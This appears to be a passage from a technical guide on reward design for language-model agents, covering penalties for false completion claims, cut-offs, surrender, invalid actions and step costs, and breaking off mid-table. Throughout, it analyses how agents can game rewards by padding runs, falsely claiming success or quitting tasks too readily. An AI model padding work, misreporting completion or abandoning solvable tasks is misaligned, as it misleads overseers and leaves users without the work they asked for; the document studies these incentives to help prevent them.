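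Embodied-Navigator shows the opposite pattern. It reached more goals, but the share of arrivals that ended correctly stayed the same. Either fewer premature stops or better steering could explain this result. Its step rewards accounted for 4.1 points of the gain in success, and guiding its choice of actions accounted for another 2.8, but neither figure isolates the effect of the penalty for stopping.

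### Recognising a penalty of the wrong size

A penalty that is too weak or too strong can lower the success rate, so designers can't tell from that rate alone which problem they have. They can use the logs described earlier to find out.

| What the logs show | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong finishes remain early, and runs get no longer when the budget grows | The penalty is too weak, or another term rewards stopping | Reduce the step penalty or raise the penalty for wrong finishes |
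| Failed runs grow longer without more successes, or finishes cluster just above the minimum | The agent is padding | Penalise the wrong claim instead of the short run |
| The agent completes the work but keeps going until a limit ends the run | The penalty is too strong, or the verifier rejects correct work | Lower the penalty and recheck the verifier's errors |
| False claims fall, but giving up immediately becomes common | The agent is avoiding the penalty through another ending | Adjust the value of that ending before raising the penalty again |

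The easiest way to detect padding is to count the actions after the last change in the task's state. Some of these will be legitimate checks, so the designer should read a sample. Opening the alarm list once before finishing is probably a check, but opening and closing the same menu nine times is not.

Run length can also mislead in the other direction. Xia and colleagues compared each guided attempt with an unguided attempt at the same problem. Attempts that fail both ways can be cut short with little loss, but those that fail only with guidance may have stopped too soon. Attempts that failed only with guidance accounted for less than 5% of the tokens saved with each of the two models they analysed. Comparing attempts at the same task before and after adding a penalty would similarly show whether longer runs turn failures into successes or only delay the failure.

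### Choosing the size

The inequalities from the earlier sections give a starting range for a flat penalty $W$. To use them, the designer needs to know how much further work helps. One way is to take runs that finished early, refuse the finish signal, and measure how far the success rate rises over the next $k$ steps. If it rises from $p$ to $q$, the earlier condition for continuing, with the verifier's error rates $f$ and $g$, gives

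$$W > \frac{kc}{(q-p)(1-f-g)} - R$$

In the earlier alarm example, this minimum was 0.33 with a perfect verifier and about 0.76 with the best OS-Themis judge.

Two limits keep the penalty from growing too large. The agent should still prefer to finish correct work, even though the verifier may reject it. If surrender is worth nothing, this requires

$$W < \frac{(1-g)R}{g}$$

The limit is about 4.6 for the same judge, which rejects 18% of correct runs, but only 1.3 for the web rules that reject 44%.

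Attempting the task must also be better than quitting at once. If a full attempt takes $n$ steps, succeeds with probability $s$ and always ends in a claim of success, this requires

$$W < \frac{sR - nc}{1-s}$$

For a 20-step task with a 50% success rate and a step penalty of 0.02, the upper limit on the penalty for wrong finishes is 0.2. Making the ten extra steps worthwhile takes a penalty of at least 0.33, so no flat penalty satisfies both conditions. Halving the step penalty resolves the conflict. The extra steps then cost 0.10 and add 0.15 to the expected reward even without a penalty for wrong finishes, and the upper limit rises to 0.6. The experiment by Xia and colleagues also suggests that designers should look for the term that makes finishing early attractive before they penalise early finishes.

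The upper limit also rises as the agent improves. At a 70% success rate, with the original step penalty, it is 1.0. A penalty that would make the agent give up at the start of training may therefore suit it later. Task selection can help at the start. Poolside dropped tasks that its initial model always or never solved, and Shi and colleagues cut 1,251 generated tasks to 436 by keeping those that an agent could complete in a text simulation. Removing tasks the agent can't solve leaves fewer runs in which it can increase its reward only by padding or giving up.

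The calculation gives a range for the penalty, and the designer has to use short training runs to choose a value. A reasonable test would compare no penalty, a value near the bottom of the range and one about twice as large, with the same tasks and every other reward fixed. Each setting needs several runs, because chance differences between runs can be as large as the penalty's effect. If the training method divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the designer should first calculate the advantages for a few typical groups, since two penalties of very different sizes may produce the same advantages.

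A comparison of penalty sizes should count successes, false completions, padding and unfinished runs, and should test more than one step limit. If two penalty sizes give similar success rates, the smaller is usually safer because it does less harm when the verifier is wrong. For most language-model agents, a modest flat penalty on false completion claims seems the best first choice, because it needs no measure of progress and doesn't reward the agent for using up time.

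## Scoring admitted failure and exhausted budgets

A penalty for false completion works only if some other ending is better for the agent. Suppose the phone agent has one step left and a 10% chance that the alarm is right. If a correct finish scores 1 and a wrong one scores −0.5, claiming success scores −0.35 on average. If a cut-off scores 0, the agent does better to let the last step pass. But if a cut-off also scores −0.5, claiming success is better, however small the chance that the alarm is right.

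Let a cut-off lose $L$. An agent on its last step that can only claim success or run out of steps should claim when

$$p > \frac{W-L}{R+W}$$

Once the cut-off penalty $L$ reaches the false-claim penalty $W$, $W$ no longer deters any claim at the limit. Allowing the agent to surrender restores the earlier claim-or-surrender threshold, however harsh the cut-off penalty is. But if surrender loses as much as a false claim, the agent again gains nothing by admitting failure.

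In group-relative training, which ending scores higher can matter more than by how much. When a group contains only false claims and cut-offs, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores, as it did with the tiny step penalties described earlier. Reversing the order would still reverse what the agent learns. The size of the gap matters again once some runs in the group succeed, but groups with no successes come from the hardest tasks, where the agent most often has to choose between bad endings.

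### When a cut-off is the worst ending

In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a model to call software tools from memory, giving it only the tools' names. A second model simulated the tools' replies, a third judged the result, and each run could last at most five turns.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tool call that succeeds | +0.1 |
| Well-formed tool call that fails | −0.1 |
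| Wrong format or a tool that doesn't exist | −0.2 |
| Calling Finish | +0.2 |
| Reaching the turn limit without Finish | −0.5 |
| Task solved, partly solved or unsolved | +1.0, +0.5 or 0 |

Leaving tool calls aside, the agent's reward for an unsolved run is 0.2 if it calls Finish and −0.5 if it reaches the limit. This difference of 0.7 serves the stated purpose of preventing endless loops. But the score for an unsolved task is 0 whether the answer admits failure or invents a result, so the agent earns the same 0.2 either way.

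If the judge gives partial credit to a run without a Finish call, a half-solved task that reaches the limit scores 0, while calling Finish on the first turn with nothing done scores 0.2. An agent whose calls usually succeed still has a reason to work, because four good calls before finishing add 0.4. But if more than half of an agent's well-formed calls fail, each further call lowers its expected reward unless that call makes a solution more likely. A weak agent early in training therefore has the most to gain from finishing at once.

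Tang and colleagues tested a way to transfer skills between models and did not compare different rewards for the endings, so the effect of the 0.7 gap is unknown. Requiring a status in the Finish call would let a designer keep the incentive to finish but award the 0.2 only for a truthful report.

### Other treatments of a cut-off

A fixed cut-off penalty can also fall within the range of scores for finished runs. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools safely, scoring each finished run from −1 to 1 against a checklist. A run that exhausts its token budget gets −0.5, because they consider incomplete runs too unreliable to score. Before other deductions, a finished run that meets 25% of the weighted criteria also gets −0.5, so an agent that expects to meet less than 25% can score higher by rambling until its budget runs out. A finished run with no written reasoning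 loses another 0.6, which raises the break-even point to 55% for such runs.

This order makes some sense for safety training, since completing a harmful task should score below never finishing it. However, an agent that does the harm early and then runs out of tokens also gets the fixed score. A designer could check the logged actions of such runs for harm even when the rest of the checklist doesn't apply.

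In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a run that is cut off earns no reward, even if the work is done. The coding agent can return to saved states of a repository, and it ends a run by approving a solution it has proposed. In training, a run without an approved proposal scores 0, the same as a wrong solution. Poolside's coding models also get zero when a run times out.

The same paper includes evidence of such a rule's effects. Li, Cheng and colleagues also trained a rival agent, FoldAgent, which hands parts of a task to temporary branches. One version, prompted to delegate in small steps, could earn the completion reward only by calling finish. At test time, the software graded the final files whether or not the agent had called finish.

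| Share of test runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, with a finish call | 31.5% | 40.8% |
| Solved, without a finish call | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| Solved in total | 49.5% | 45.2% |

Training raised the solve rate by 9.3 points if only signalled solutions count, but lowered it by 4.3 points if runs are scored on the final state of the files. Unsignalled solutions fell by more than signalled ones rose, so the agent did not simply add a finish call to work it was already completing. The average run also shrank from 132 turns to 96, which suggests that the agent sometimes stopped too soon.

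For the version of FoldAgent with its original prompt, the software graded the final files during training too. Its success rate rose from 31.7% to 43.3%, but only 17% of its runs ended with a finish call, up from 4%, so at least 26% of all runs solved the task without signalling it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the finish rule, because the two versions also differ in their prompts, training tasks and one penalty, and each was trained only once. Still, the results fit the incentives, since the agent learned to signal completion much more often when unsignalled work earned nothing. A compromise is to give half credit to runs that solve the task but are cut off, as in the training of FrogNano, which a later section describes.

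TreeFlex also reduces cut-offs directly. During the last three turns of a coding run, the agent working on the code may call only finish. This avoids wasting completed work, but it turns cut-offs into claims of success unless the agent can report failure in that call.

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds no separate penalty for a time-out. Its language model writes plans for teams of game characters, and the game detects success. Success earns a bonus of 0.45 and up to 0.15 for speed. A timed-out plan earns neither bonus but can still earn up to 0.15 for the actions completed and up to 0.25 for being a suitable length. A deadlock, in which characters wait for one another indefinitely, loses 1. This leniency towards time-outs suits a system with no finish signal, because there are no false claims to deter. If an agent could lose reward for falsely claiming to have finished but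 had no way to admit failure, the same leniency would make running out of time its safest option when in doubt.

The table compares the four rewards, leaving out rewards and penalties for individual actions.

| Source | Correct completion | Finish without success | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.2 if wholly unsolved | −0.5 if wholly unsolved |
| Loye and colleagues | Up to 1 | As low as −1, or −1.6 without reasoning | −0.5 |
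| Li, Cheng and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| You and colleagues | Up to 1 | No finish signal | Up to 0.4 |

### Time limits and real endings

Some training methods use a second model, called a critic, to estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Tang and colleagues used for their tool-calling model, is one of them. When a run stops, the software has to decide whether the critic should count anything beyond that point. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set the critic's target $y$ as follows, where $r$ is the reward for the last step and $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the state it led to:

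$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the run} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a 25-step limit exists only to save computing time, and the phone agent reaches it halfway through a long task, in a state worth 0.6. Each step carries a penalty of 0.02, and there is no discounting. If the software treats the limit as a real ending, the target for the last step is −0.02, and the critic learns that being halfway through a long task is worthless. If the software instead adds the estimated value of the state reached, the target is 0.58. Pardo and colleagues call the first treatment a common mistake in tasks with no natural time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the second treatment in simulated walking robots, especially those that often reached the limit.

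Those robots walk until the software stops them, whereas a phone agent has a task to finish. If the agent will face the same limit in use, the cut-off is a real ending and should have the value the designer assigned to it. The critic then needs the number of remaining steps as an input, because the same screen is worth less with one step left than with twenty.

Continuing the value estimate past the limit can also change how the endings rank. With a step penalty of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth −2, so a false claim at −0.5 is the better option. Without discounting, the value of the loop has no lower bound.

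Group-relative training has no critic, so it can't estimate what would have happened after the budget limit. The designer has to score the cut-off run or leave it out of training. Leaving it out avoids punishing slow but sound work, though it also removes the pressure to finish.

#### Runs that the training software stops

Training software can also stop a run because it looks hopeless. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that solve mathematics problems. At each token, the software measures how much less likely the chosen token was than the model's top choice. It stops the run when the running average of this gap exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the critic predicts a good result. The stopped run gets −1, and the critic counts no value beyond that point.

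Pardo and colleagues would continue the estimate at a time limit, but here the software stops the run because it predicts failure. Whether the stop should count as a real ending depends on how good the prediction is. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.3%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO, and training used 22% fewer tokens. Without the −1 penalty it scored 43.7%, so early stopping beat ordinary PPO only when the stop counted as a failure. Stopping runs at random at the same rate gave 42.4%.

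On average, 2.7% of training runs would have reached a correct answer if the software had not stopped them. The target was to stop a quarter of all runs, so if the software met it, roughly one stopped run in nine was a mistake. The method relies on signs of hesitation, so it also has trouble detecting a model that is confidently wrong.

If a wrong answer scores 0, being stopped is worse than answering wrongly, which could teach the model to rush. Li, Zhou and colleagues found little sign of rushing in a smaller model. When they let runs continue past the stopping point to measure their full length, the runs were about as long as those under ordinary PPO. They haven't yet tested the method on agents that use tools.

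### Tasks that cannot be done

When a task is impossible, the agent should admit failure, but a completion reward gives it nothing for doing so. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, included such tasks in the training of customer-service agents by making tools fail in controlled ways. In some episodes, the original route still works and the agent may only need to retry. In others, the software blocks one route and the agent has to find another. In the rest, the software blocks every route, so the agent should stop and escalate the case.

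A completed task earns up to 1, with deductions for long runs and repeated calls. An incomplete one earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the required actions the agent performed. An agent that performs half of the required actions on an impossible task gets 0.15 whether it escalates the case or claims success, provided it hasn't repeated itself too often. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for correct abstention because such a reward might encourage agents to stop too early on tasks they could solve.

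Chen and colleagues relied instead on written guidance telling the agent to escalate once all routes had failed, and on gradually adding impossible episodes to the training. On unseen retail tasks with tool failures, training raised the success rate from 20.1% to 26.4% when the agent no longer had the guidance. With working tools, the rate barely changed, from 64.3% to 64.5%, so including impossible episodes did no visible harm to ordinary work. But the test scored only solvable tasks, and they do not claim that the agent learned when to abstain.

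*Synthesize and Reward*, which a later section covers, directly rewards abstention. Loye and colleagues provide related evidence from rewarding agents for refusing harmful requests. Of their 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful. They compared their checklist with a simpler rule that gave a reward of 1 on a harmful request only if the agent refused without calling any tool, and on a harmless request if the agent called a tool. The table shows the effect on a separate test of ordinary tool use.

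| Model | Before training | Checklist | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.3% | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.4% | 71.0% | 0.0% |

The two Qwen models lost three to four points as they learned to refuse. The third model broke down under the simple rule, mostly repeating text or failing to call tools. Rewarding refusals may not be the cause, since the model also broke down under a reward based on another model's safety verdicts. The results are only a rough guide to abstention on impossible tasks. An agent can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, but it usually has to try a task to discover that it is impossible, and a reward for giving up could discourage it from trying.

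### When surrender is too easy

Some agents quit tasks too readily when allowed to, even without training. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents an instruction that let them exit a task. They also tested a separate check in which the same model decided after every step whether to end the run. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

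| Model | No early exit | Exit instruction | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% | 61.2% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

The exit instruction alone shortened Mistral's runs by an average of 8.5 steps, but the steps taken after the last useful progress fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Most of the steps it cut were therefore useful work. Combining the instruction with the check prevented most of the damage here, but in BabyAI, a grid-based navigation game, Mistral's success rate still fell from 49.1% to 35.7%.

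A reward for surrender would strengthen this tendency. Suppose an attempt takes $n$ steps and succeeds with probability $s$, after which the agent reports the outcome truthfully. The attempt is better than surrendering at once when

$$s > \frac{nc}{R-S}$$

The next table applies this to a 20-step task with $R = 1$ and $c = 0.02$. The last column gives the earlier threshold for claiming success, with $W = 0.5$.

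| Reward for surrender ($S$) | Attempting is better when $s$ exceeds | Claiming is better when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A higher reward for surrender makes the agent more careful about claiming success but less willing to try. Lowering the step penalty reduces this tradeoff. At a penalty of 0.005 per step, an attempt needs only a 20% chance of success to be worthwhile, even when surrender earns 0.5.

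If the designer knows which training tasks are impossible, as Chen and colleagues do, the reward can depend on whether giving up was justified. Suppose giving up earns 0.5 on an impossible task and loses 0.25 on a solvable one. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, giving up immediately earns −0.10 on average. After trying every route, the agent might be 90% sure that the task is impossible, which raises the expected reward for giving up to about 0.43. With these values, giving up immediately has a negative expected reward only if impossible tasks make up less than a third of the training set. On a solvable task that is too hard for the agent, admitting failure still loses less than falsely claiming success.

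### Choosing an order

| Order of the failed endings | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|
| All equal | Claim success whenever there is any chance of being right |
| False claim above cut-off, with no way to surrender | Claim success before the limit, however poor the work |
| Cut-off above surrender and false claim | Run out of steps instead of reporting failure |
| Surrender first, then cut-off, then false claim | Report failure when success is unlikely |

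The last order is the best default for most agents, provided admitting failure scores well below a correct finish. Starting values could be 1 for a correct finish, 0 for admitting failure and −0.5 for a false claim of success. A run that exhausts its budget could get half of what a claim of success would have received, which is 0.5 if the work is done and −0.25 if it isn't.

With these values, running out of steps is always worth half as much as claiming success, before step penalties. The agent does better to claim success when the claim's expected value is positive and to surrender when it is negative, so it never gains by waiting for the limit. Completed work still earns something if the agent fails to signal it. This scheme requires the verifier to grade cut-off runs. If it can't, a flat −0.25 for running out of steps preserves the order but gives the agent no credit for finishing the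 work without signaling it.

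## Penalising invalid actions and invalid final calls

An agent can finish a task correctly and still waste half its steps on output that the environment can't use. Designers commonly subtract a small penalty for each "invalid action", but the phrase covers different faults in different papers, so the same penalty can be trivial in one design and outweigh the reward for success in another. The final call can also be invalid, and the agent can then lose credit for a finished task because of one badly written line.

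### Four faults under one name

Suppose the phone agent can also open apps by name. While setting the alarm, it can go wrong in four ways:

- Unparseable output: it writes a tap with no coordinates, so the software cannot turn the text into an action.
- Disallowed action: it taps a greyed-out Save button. The action is well formed, but the app does not permit it at that point.
- Tool error: it asks the phone to open an app called "Alarms", and the phone returns an error because no such app exists.
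- No effect: it swipes up on a list that is already at its end. The software accepts the action, and nothing changes.

Some tool errors and actions with no effect are not really mistakes. A tool error may come from a network fault, or may give the agent useful information, as when a coding agent runs a test to see whether it fails. An action with no effect may be a deliberate wait.

For example, an 18-step run might set the alarm correctly but include one unparseable output, three disallowed actions, two tool errors and four actions with no effect. The table shows the run's reward with a 0.1 penalty for each fault.

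| Faults that lose 0.1 | Number in the run | Reward if success earns 10 | Reward if success earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output only | 1 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Also disallowed actions | 4 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Also tool errors | 6 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Also actions with no effect | 10 | 9.0 | 0 |

The definition hardly matters with the larger success reward, but with the smaller one, the broadest definition gives this successful run the same score as a failed run with no faults.

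The environment also affects which invalid actions a designer can count. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare ALFWorld, the household tasks mentioned earlier, with WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." after every disallowed action. If the agent clicks on something that is not on the page, WebShop returns the page unchanged, without a message. Dupty and colleagues therefore counted only unparseable output as invalid in WebShop. By these counts, one trained agent had an invalid-action rate of 4.08% in ALFWorld and 0.14% in WebShop, but more than 40% of its steps in each environment repeated an earlier action or observation.

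### Ten for success, or one

That agent's training method was GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation, 2025), which compares individual actions taken from the same state as well as whole runs. Several later papers on ALFWorld and WebShop use its reward scale of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and subtract 0.1 for each invalid action. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty only to output that breaks the required format or cannot be parsed. Its software records disallowed actions separately and does not penalise them. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same amounts and also penalises only badly formatted actions.

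With a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per fault, 100 faults would cancel a success. The usual limits of 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop prevent this. Even a success with 49 faults would earn 5.1, so every success scores above every failure.

*STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty of 0.1 for both environments but rewards success with only 1. Ten faults therefore cancel out a success, and a successful run with eleven scores lower than a failed run with none. For search questions, where a run has at most four turns, the penalty is reduced to 0.01.

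Group-relative training can discourage successful runs if the success reward is too small relative to the fault penalties. Suppose each fault is penalised by 0.1, one of eight runs succeeds after 12 faults, and the other seven fail without any. With a success reward of 10, the successful run scores 8.8 and gets an advantage of +2.65. With a success reward of 1, it scores −0.2 and its advantage is −2.65, so training makes the only successful run less likely.

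If disallowed actions counted as faults, twelve in a run would not be unusual early in training. In Dupty and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained for 25 steps without a penalty received "Nothing happens." on 46% of its steps, or about 21 times per run. Its successful runs were probably shorter, with fewer of these responses. Qi and colleagues do not specify which faults they count. Their model of similar size reached 92.2% success on ALFWorld, so the penalty evidently did not prevent learning, perhaps because it applied mainly to unparseable output.

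### Penalties that depend on the outcome

A penalty for faults can also apply only when the run succeeds. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to plan the synthesis of a molecule by working backwards to ingredients a laboratory can buy. A completed route earns a reward of 1, minus deductions for long searches and long routes. It also loses 0.05 for each turn with a tool error or no valid tool call. A run that never makes a valid call gets −1.5, and every other failure gets −1.

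As the formula is written, the 0.05 penalty affects only completed routes, which is useful in group-relative training. If failed runs were also penalised for each fault, a group in which every run failed would be ranked by number of faults, much as a tiny step penalty ranks failures by length. Here all ordinary failures score the same, so training does not favour those with fewer faults. The drawback is that a failing run can avoid the −1.5 with one valid call at the start, then produce any number of malformed turns without lowering its score further.

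Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, instead combine a very small penalty with credit for partial progress. Their agents coordinate several services, for example booking a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time. The reward is

$$R = 0.85\,\Delta P - 0.20\,\Delta V - 0.01\,n_{\text{invalid}} + 0.10\,I_F + 0.05\,I_F I_D\, e$$

$\Delta P$ is the increase in the weighted share of task checks passed, $\Delta V$ is the increase in the share of constraints violated, and $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid actions. $I_F$ is 1 if all the checks pass and the final answer is valid, and 0 otherwise. The last term rewards speed when the agent has also followed the rules for finding tools. If a check makes up a tenth of the total weight, passing it earns 0.085, so the agent still gains even if it makes eight invalid actions.

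Dupty and colleagues penalise repeated observations instead of trying to identify invalid actions. Their software records the observations in the current run and subtracts 1/40 of the success reward whenever a new observation matches an earlier one. The first "Nothing happens." carries no penalty, but every later one does, whichever action caused it. The rule also covers clicks that WebShop silently ignores, because an unchanged page is a repeated observation.

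This rule depends on the wording of the environment's messages. If each error contained a new timestamp, none would match an earlier one, and the agent could make any number of errors without penalty. The rule also penalises harmless repetition, such as looking at the alarm list a second time before finishing.

The next table shows how many faults reduce a success to the score of a failure without faults, ignoring other deductions.

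| Source | What loses reward | Penalty | Faults that cancel a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tao and colleagues | Unparseable output | 0.1, with 10 for success | 100 |
| Qi and colleagues, household and shopping tasks | "Invalid actions" | 0.1, with 1 for success | 10 |
| Qi and colleagues, search questions | "Invalid actions" | 0.01, with 1 for success | 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Turns with a tool error or no valid call | 0.05, with 1 for success and −1 for failure | 40 |
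| Yu and colleagues | "Invalid actions" | 0.01, with 0.95 to 1 for success | 95 to 100 |
| Dupty and colleagues | Repeated observations | 1/40 of the success reward | 40 |

### Charging the whole run or the faulty step

Yu and colleagues include the penalties in each run's total reward and give all the agent's text in that run the same advantage. If eight attempts at the alarm task succeed and the only difference between them is an unparseable tap in one, training discourages everything the agent wrote in that attempt, including a well-timed terminate call.

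Poolside's tool-error penalty, described earlier, avoids this by applying only to the text of the faulty step. This works well when that step contains the mistake, as with missing coordinates, but less well for the greyed-out Save button, where the mistake may be a time field that the agent left empty three steps before.

Chen, Tao and colleagues combine the two approaches. The penalty lowers both the run's total reward, which affects every step, and the discounted sum of rewards from each step onward. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a fault at step 7 lowers the discounted sum by 0.1 at step 7 and by 0.09 at step 5, but doesn't change it at step 8. The software uses these sums to compare actions taken from the same observation in attempts at the same task. It treats a malformed action and its well-formed version as different actions, so it can compare them directly.

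Discounting also penalises disallowed actions indirectly. With the same discount factor, a success reward of 10 is worth about 6.0 from ten steps away and 5.7 from eleven. A wasted step therefore loses about 0.3 in this example, three times the explicit penalty for bad formatting.

### Testing the penalty by itself

Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld for 100 steps, with the same tasks and random seed. The only difference was that they applied their penalty for repeated observations to just one copy. They then tested both on the same 128 runs in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones.

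| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Share of actions that were allowed, familiar scenes | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Disallowed actions after the first, per run, familiar scenes | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Steps that repeated an observation, familiar scenes | 59.3% | 37.0% |

The gain in familiar scenes is about three times the sampling error for tests of this size, but each setting had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for part of it. The order of events is evidence that the penalty helped. By training step 50, the share of steps that returned "Nothing happens." had fallen to 31% with the penalty, compared with 44% without it. Success during training was still about equal then, and the difference appeared afterwards.

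In one test, both agents picked up a mug that they had to cool. The agent without the penalty then kept issuing a command to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens." The agent with the penalty went to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

Longer training seems to remove most disallowed actions anyway. After 300 steps, 97.4% of the penalised agent's actions were allowed, compared with 98.0% for an agent trained with GiGPO and no repetition penalty. But exact repeats of a failed action made up only 24% of the penalised agent's disallowed actions, compared with 51% of the other agent's. These percentages are based on about 40 disallowed actions per agent, and the two agents were also trained with different algorithms.

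Dupty and colleagues report that a penalty of 1/100 of the success reward performed no better than the baseline and that 1/10 made training unstable. Early in training, the unpenalised model repeated an observation about 33 times per run. At that rate, the penalties in one run would add up to about a third of the success reward at 1/100, 0.8 of it at 1/40 and 3.3 times it at 1/10. This may also be why Qi and colleagues could use a ratio of 1/10 without trouble, since they penalised a rare fault and the total was much smaller.

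A penalty of 1/40 may be too large for an agent that can end its own run. In ALFWorld, the failed runs continued to the step limit, so the agent could not avoid penalties by leaving. With a finish signal it can, and the penalties then work like a higher step penalty. Suppose a share $v$ of steps are faulty and each fault loses $x$. If quitting at once is worth nothing and wrong finishes carry no penalty, an attempt of $n$ steps with success probability $s$ is worthwhile when

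$$sR > n(c + vx)$$

In the earlier 20-step example, with $R = 1$ and $c = 0.02$, the threshold was 40%. If 1% of the agent's steps are unparseable and each is penalised by 0.1, the threshold rises to 42%. But if the penalty also covers disallowed actions and 32% of steps are faulty, as for the unpenalised agent in the table, the threshold rises to 104%, so even certain success would not justify the attempt and the agent would fall into the inaction trap. Lowering the penalty to 0.01 reduces the threshold to about 46%.

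### Invalid final calls

An invalid completion can be malformed, like the terminate call with no status in the alarm example, or have the wrong content, such as a written answer when the task required only an action. Buying the wrong size in WebShop is still a valid completion, because the site accepts the purchase and scores it as a poor match.

The agent's loss from an invalid call depends mainly on whether the call ends the run. If the software returns an error and lets the agent try again, the agent incurs one step penalty and one fault penalty. If the software ends the run and scores it as a failure, the agent loses the whole completion reward.

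Suppose all eight runs set the alarm correctly, but three end with a malformed terminate call that scores 0. Those three get an advantage of −1.29, so training also discourages the correct work before the call. If all eight make the same mistake, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. An extra penalty for invalid final calls, like a flat penalty on every failed run, would change neither result. The agent can learn the correct format from such comparisons only if it already gets the format right sometimes.

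Under the reward used by Yu and colleagues, a run that passes every check but gives an invalid final answer loses the completion bonuses, worth 0.10 to 0.15. It still earns up to 0.85 for the work if the answer is not itself one of the checks.

It is usually better to catch the fault before scoring. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JAZ, a framework in which the agent writes Python code and finishes by returning a value. A programmer can require the value to have a certain type, such as a number, or to pass a custom test. In experiments on AppWorld and on a simulated year of student life, such a test kept the agent working if it returned before attempting every task. For the alarm task, a designer could require an empty answer, and the software would reject an unneeded sentence before it reached the verifier.

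Rejecting a badly formed call, unlike refusing a wrong claim of completion, gives the agent no information about whether its claim is right, so the agent cannot use the rejection as a substitute for checking. A test that detects unattempted tasks does give such information, and a designer who uses one in training should expect the agent to rely on it.

### When to fix the interface first

Software can prevent some faults by removing the agent's chance to make them. Before the agent sees its options, the environment built by Zhu and colleagues removes chemical reactions that would create a loop or duplicate an earlier step. In *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the software cuts off reasoning that has stopped making progress and inserts the markers that close the reasoning and open the action, so the model cannot get those markers wrong.

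Teaching the format before reinforcement learning can help too. Wang, Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on filtered examples of its own output. It then reached 81.6% success on WebShop, compared with 61.3% without this stage. The fine-tuning also removed other low-quality actions, so format alone does not account for the 20-point gain. In their main comparisons, every training method had the same format penalty, so the penalty does not explain the differences in their results.

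An alternative that drops every run containing an invalid or empty turn reached 76.2%. Dropping runs becomes wasteful as tasks get longer. If 1% of steps are faulty, the share of runs with at least one fault rises from 14% at 15 steps to 39% at 50 steps.

A better interface does not prevent every invalid action. The ALFWorld prompt used by Dupty and colleagues listed every allowed action at every step, yet after 100 training steps the agent trained without a penalty still chose something not on the list 32% of the time. A penalty is reasonable here because the agent already had the information it needed to choose a valid action.

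The designer should therefore fix the interface first when nearly every run has the same fault, when the environment gives no message after a rejected action, when the parser rejects text whose meaning is clear, or when the instructions do not say what the final call should contain. In those cases a penalty either falls on nearly every run, which leaves the agent no difference to learn from, or punishes the agent for something it could not have known. For the phone agent, this means returning a message after a tap on a disabled button and allowing another attempt after a malformed terminate call. If faults remain, a penalty of about 0.01, with a completion reward of 1, is a cautious starting value. It should apply to unparseable output and to exact repeats of an action that has just failed, but not to a first failed attempt or to errors caused by the environment.

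## Charging for ordinary steps

An agent trained only on a completion reward has no reason to keep its runs short. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, and its tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training. By the earlier continue-or-stop inequality, an agent that loses no reward for a tool call should make one whenever the call raises its chance of success even slightly. A penalty for each step removes that incentive, but it also gives an agent that expects to fail a reason to quit. The strength of that reason depends on which runs and steps the penalty applies to.

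### The same three runs under three designs

Suppose the phone agent makes three attempts at a task. The first fails after 3 steps, the second succeeds after 24, and the third succeeds after 8. Before deductions, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Design | Rule | Failure, 3 steps | Success, 24 steps | Success, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 0.05 for every step | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
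| Allowance | 0.05 for every step after the 12th | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
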